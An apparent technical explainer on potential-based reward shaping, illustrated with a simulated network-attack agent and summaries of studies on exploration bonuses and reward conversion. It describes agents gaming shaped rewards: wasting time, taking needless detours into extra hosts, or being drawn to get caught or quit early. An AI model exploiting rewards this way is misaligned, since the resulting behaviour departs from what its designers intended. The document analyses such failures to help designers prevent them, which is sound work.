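In the three-host network, suppose the only subgoal is to capture a first host and the constant is 5. Taking A earns 2, taking B after it loses 3, and taking G earns 92 on either route. This potential, like the remaining cost, doesn't encourage the attacker to take B. The designer doesn't need a map to use it, but it is a coarser guide. If the attacker could reach two hosts from outside and only one led to G, capturing either would complete the subgoal, so both would look equally good.

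### Converting a bonus automatically

Some bonuses, such as an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state, are hard to express as a potential because they depend on the agent's history. Forbes and Roberts (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)*, proposed a conversion that needs no explicit potential. The program gives the agent every bonus as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step, enlarging each one to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 5 received a hundred steps before the end becomes a deduction of 13.7.

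The conversion works only if a bonus never depends on what the agent does afterwards. It therefore works for a bonus for capturing a host, but not for one that the program adds to an earlier capture once the host turns out to be on the route to the goal.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the method so that the program can take each bonus back after a fixed delay, or at the end if that comes sooner. They also proved that repayment schemes of this general kind cover every potential-based reward that preserves the best policy. In their test, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. These are the results for the setting with the largest exploration bonus, at γ = 0.995:

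| Exploration bonus | Average steps to the goal after training | Training steps before performance settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | |
| Kept | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Repaid at the end | Did not learn | |
| Repaid at the end, with the average bonus subtracted from each payment | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| Repaid after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

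The agent that kept its bonuses learned to waste time, much as an attacker with host bonuses takes detours. Deducting all the bonuses on the last step failed because a learner then initially assigns a low value to the later part of an episode, where the goal is. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus fixed that, but the agent still took about 15 more steps than the best agents. An optimal policy under this reward would not take those extra steps, so they reflect unfinished learning.

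Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in taking the bonuses back late, because the agent takes longer to discover that they are worthless and so follows them for longer. An attack agent would also follow them into useless hosts for longer. A delay of ten steps looks like the best trade-off in these figures, although each row appears to come from a single training run.

Deducting a bonus late becomes unworkable in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 5 requires a deduction of about 116,000 after 1,000 steps. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents never scored a point when all their bonuses were deducted at the end. Agents did better with shorter delays, but still worse than when they kept the bonus.

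Their own method does not subtract the bonus later. It estimates how much base reward and how much bonus each action leads to in the long run. If an action is worse than the agent's current policy on base reward, the method cuts the action's bonus until it is worse overall too. If the action is at least as good on base reward, the method raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

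With perfect estimates, this rule would leave A's bonus at 5 and cut B's to just under 3. The direct route then returns 99 and the detour slightly less, so the best policy skips B. But because the returns are so close, a Boltzmann-rational agent like the one described earlier would take B about half the time. With potential-based shaping, the gap between the returns stays at 3, and the same agent would take B about 5% of the time.

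The proof also assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy it could clearly improve by changing one action. Estimates are poor early in training, so the most successful version phased in the correction. Over 20 runs it beat the agents that kept the full bonus, which is good evidence for the method in a game where exploration is the main difficulty. But the thin margin seems a serious drawback for an attack agent whose designer wants few extra break-ins.

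### Why an earlier conversion failed

In 2015, Harutyunyan and others proposed a method that learns a potential from any bonus. It reverses the sign of the bonus, estimates the long-run total for each action in each state, and uses that total as the potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this method can change the best policy.

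The problem arises because the potential depends on the action. Ordinary shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so their order stays the same. When each action has its own potential, the agent has to add the potentials back before it compares actions. The 2015 method omitted this step on the grounds that the potentials start at zero. But Behboudian and colleagues proved that the agent must add back the current potential, which moves away from zero as the agent learns.

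Suppose an attacker holds A and gets a bonus of 5 for taking B. The learned potential is −5 for taking B and 0 for taking G. Under the base reward, B is worth 94 and G is worth 97. Subtracting the potentials gives 99 for B and 97 for G, so the attacker takes B, as it would if it kept the bonus.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a four-square grid where agents received bonuses for moving away from the goal. Agents trained with the 2015 method never learned the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back fixed this, but then even helpful bonuses slowed learning.

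Their alternative keeps the bonus out of the reward. The agent learns the value of the bonuses separately, favours actions that earn them, and gradually reduces their weight to zero. This worked with both helpful and harmful advice, but the researchers tuned how fast the bonus faded separately for each kind, and a designer often can't tell in advance which kind a bonus will be. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* test, performance fell sharply as the bonus faded.

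### Break-ins that the base reward allows

Shaping preserves the best attack under the base reward, even if that attack is wide. If the designer counts the 5 points for each of A and B as part of the goal, the attacker takes B with or without shaping. For the same reason, adding a potential-based bonus on top of an existing bonus doesn't make the existing one safe. The designer has to replace the existing bonus with the potential-based one.

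Potential-based shaping also preserves ties between policies. If actions carry no penalty and there is no discounting, the detour through B remains as good as the direct route. The same is true for a language-model agent rewarded only for the flag. Even a tiny penalty per action in the base reward would make an optimal agent prefer the direct route, although a real learner might need a larger one to learn that preference.

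With the default rewards of NASim's generator, taking over an extra host that needs only one exploit breaks even, so the wider and narrower attacks tie. In potential-based form, the host bonus cancels by the end of the episode, and the narrower attack is again better by 1.

### What the potential does to a learner

Wiewiora's equivalence shows how a potential acts on an agent that is still learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns, one for each action in each state. After every action it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best estimate in the next state. Suppose one agent receives shaping, while another receives none but starts with every estimate higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make identical changes to their tables, because the potentials enter each agent's update in the same way:

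r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

They also choose the same actions if the choice depends only on the differences between estimates within a state, as it does under the usual exploration rules. With neural networks, the equivalence holds only roughly.

Suppose all estimates start at zero, there is no discounting, and each new estimate replaces the old one. With the host count as its potential, the agent behaves as if its estimates started at 5 in the state where it holds A and at 10 where it holds A and B. If it happens to try B first, its estimate for B becomes −3 + 10 = 7, which is higher than the 5 for going straight to G. On the next attack it takes B again. Because it has already taken G from there once, its estimate for B rises to −3 + 97 = 94. An agent that always picks the highest estimate will never try the direct route.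 It would need random exploration to discover that the route is worth 97.

With the remaining cost, the estimates start at −3 in both states. Trying B gives −3 − 3 = −6, so on the next attack the agent goes straight to G and discovers the 97.

If A led to ten hosts like B, the host count would lead the learner to break into all ten, because each one raises the starting estimate by 5 and reduces the reward by only 3. A reward with the right optimum can therefore produce more break-ins during training than the base reward alone.

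Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's starting estimates are wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the true optimal value of each square as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, the agent learned quickly but was unsteady for a while, and starting them at 0.01 fixed the unsteadiness.

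Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant in every state except the final ones, because changing the starting estimates of a neural network is awkward. If each action costs 3 and γ is 0.99, lowering the potential by 300 adds 3 to every ordinary step, which cancels the cost. It also adds 300 to the last step, however the attack ends. In NASimEmu, where the attacker can choose to stop, an agent in early training might learn to do so immediately. Müller and Kudenko warn that this effect can draw exploration towards any ending or away from all of them.

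The lava experiment shows a similar effect. Because the potential was negative everywhere except at the endings, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. With the wider view, agents died in 23% of episodes during the first 500,000 training steps without shaping, 29% with the path distance, and 53% with the straight-line distance. Lowering the potential next to the lava didn't help (56%). An attack simulator that ends the episode when a defender detects the intruder would also reward getting caught, since detection would raise a large negative potential to zero.

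### Agents that see only part of the network

The shaping rewards still cancel if the program calculates the potential from the full map and the agent sees only part of it. But some agents take past rewards as an input, and the shaping can then reveal information about the map that the agent is supposed to discover.

Suppose A leads to two hosts and only one of them leads to G. After capturing either, the agent can run a scan that costs 1 to see where that host leads. If the potential is minus the true remaining cost of the exploits, capturing the right host gives a reward of 0 and capturing the wrong one gives −3. The agent can therefore skip the scan and tell from its reward whether it captured the right host, but this policy doesn't work on a network without shaping rewards.

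To avoid this, the potential should depend only on what the agent has seen. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of agents that track a smell to its source, shows that the best policy also stays the same when the potential depends on the agent's belief, which is the probability it gives to each possible state. In the example, if both hosts are equally likely to lead to G, capturing either one lowers the expected remaining cost from 6 to 4.5. The reward is the same for both hosts, and only the scan moves the estimate to 3 or 6. The attacker might still break into the wrong host first, because the base reward justifies that search.

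A narrow view can also make shaping harder to use. In a version of the grid task with a wall in place of the lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the agents' view from seven squares across to five. Three of ten agents with the path-distance potential then never learned the task, while all ten without shaping did. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for steps without progress, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

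### Attacks that run out of time

An attack that times out needs the same reset as one that succeeds, but this is easy to miss in code. For example, the program may subtract the bonuses only when the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose an agent finishes 15% of its attacks, about the rate of the weaker algorithm on NASimJax's 40-host networks. It then keeps the bonus of 5 for B in the other 85%, which adds 4.25 on average. That exceeds the penalty of 3 for B, so the detour again raises the agent's expected reward, unless it makes the agent noticeably less likely to finish.

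Leaving the remaining-cost potential in place at the time limit does less damage. An attacker that stops far from the goal ends with a lower total than one that stops nearby, but taking B doesn't reduce the remaining cost, so it earns nothing. The error can still change the best policy, for instance by favouring a safe step towards the goal over a slim chance of reaching it.

### When the attack itself should be narrower

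Potential-based shaping can't reduce intrusion below the level that is best under the base reward. Suppose a penalty is written in potential-based form, with a potential of −5 for each host taken. The agent loses 5 for taking A and another 5 for taking B, but gets it all back at the end, so the returns are 94 and 91 again. Müller and Kudenko make the related point that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the original reward, because shaping can't create it.

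An ordinary penalty, which the agent never gets back, can make the attack narrower by changing which attack is best. In the earlier network, the only exploit from A to G works one time in five, while the route through B always works. The direct route returns 82 on average and the route through B returns 91, so the best attack under the base reward captures B. With a penalty of p for each captured host, the returns become 82 − 2p and 91 − 3p. The attacker skips B if p is more than 9, and does better not to attack if p is more than 41.

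The right penalty differs between networks. If the direct exploit worked only one time in ten, p would have to be more than 24. In the original example, the narrower attack avoids one extra takeover but involves an average of four failed exploits against G, which might set off alarms or crash a service on a real system.

A constraint needs no such balancing. If the designer removes every action against B, the attacker goes straight to G, whatever the rewards are. The constraint also holds from the first step of training, before the agent has learned anything from a penalty or shaping. But it is rigid, so a limit of two captured hosts makes the goal unreachable on a network that requires three. Language models write their own commands, so something outside the agent, such as a firewall, has to enforce the constraint.

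Shaping suits cases where the base reward already describes the attack the designer wants and the agent only needs help finding it. If compromising an extra host does some harm, but a better chance of success could outweigh it, the designer should add a penalty to the base reward. If the attacker must never touch certain hosts, the designer should use a constraint.

A designer can also combine these tools, as long as the penalty is added first. With a penalty of 10 per host in the network above, the direct route returns 62 and the route through B returns 61. Any potential added afterwards preserves that difference of 1. But if the potential is minus the remaining cost, the designer should recalculate it with the penalty included, or it will still point the learner towards B.
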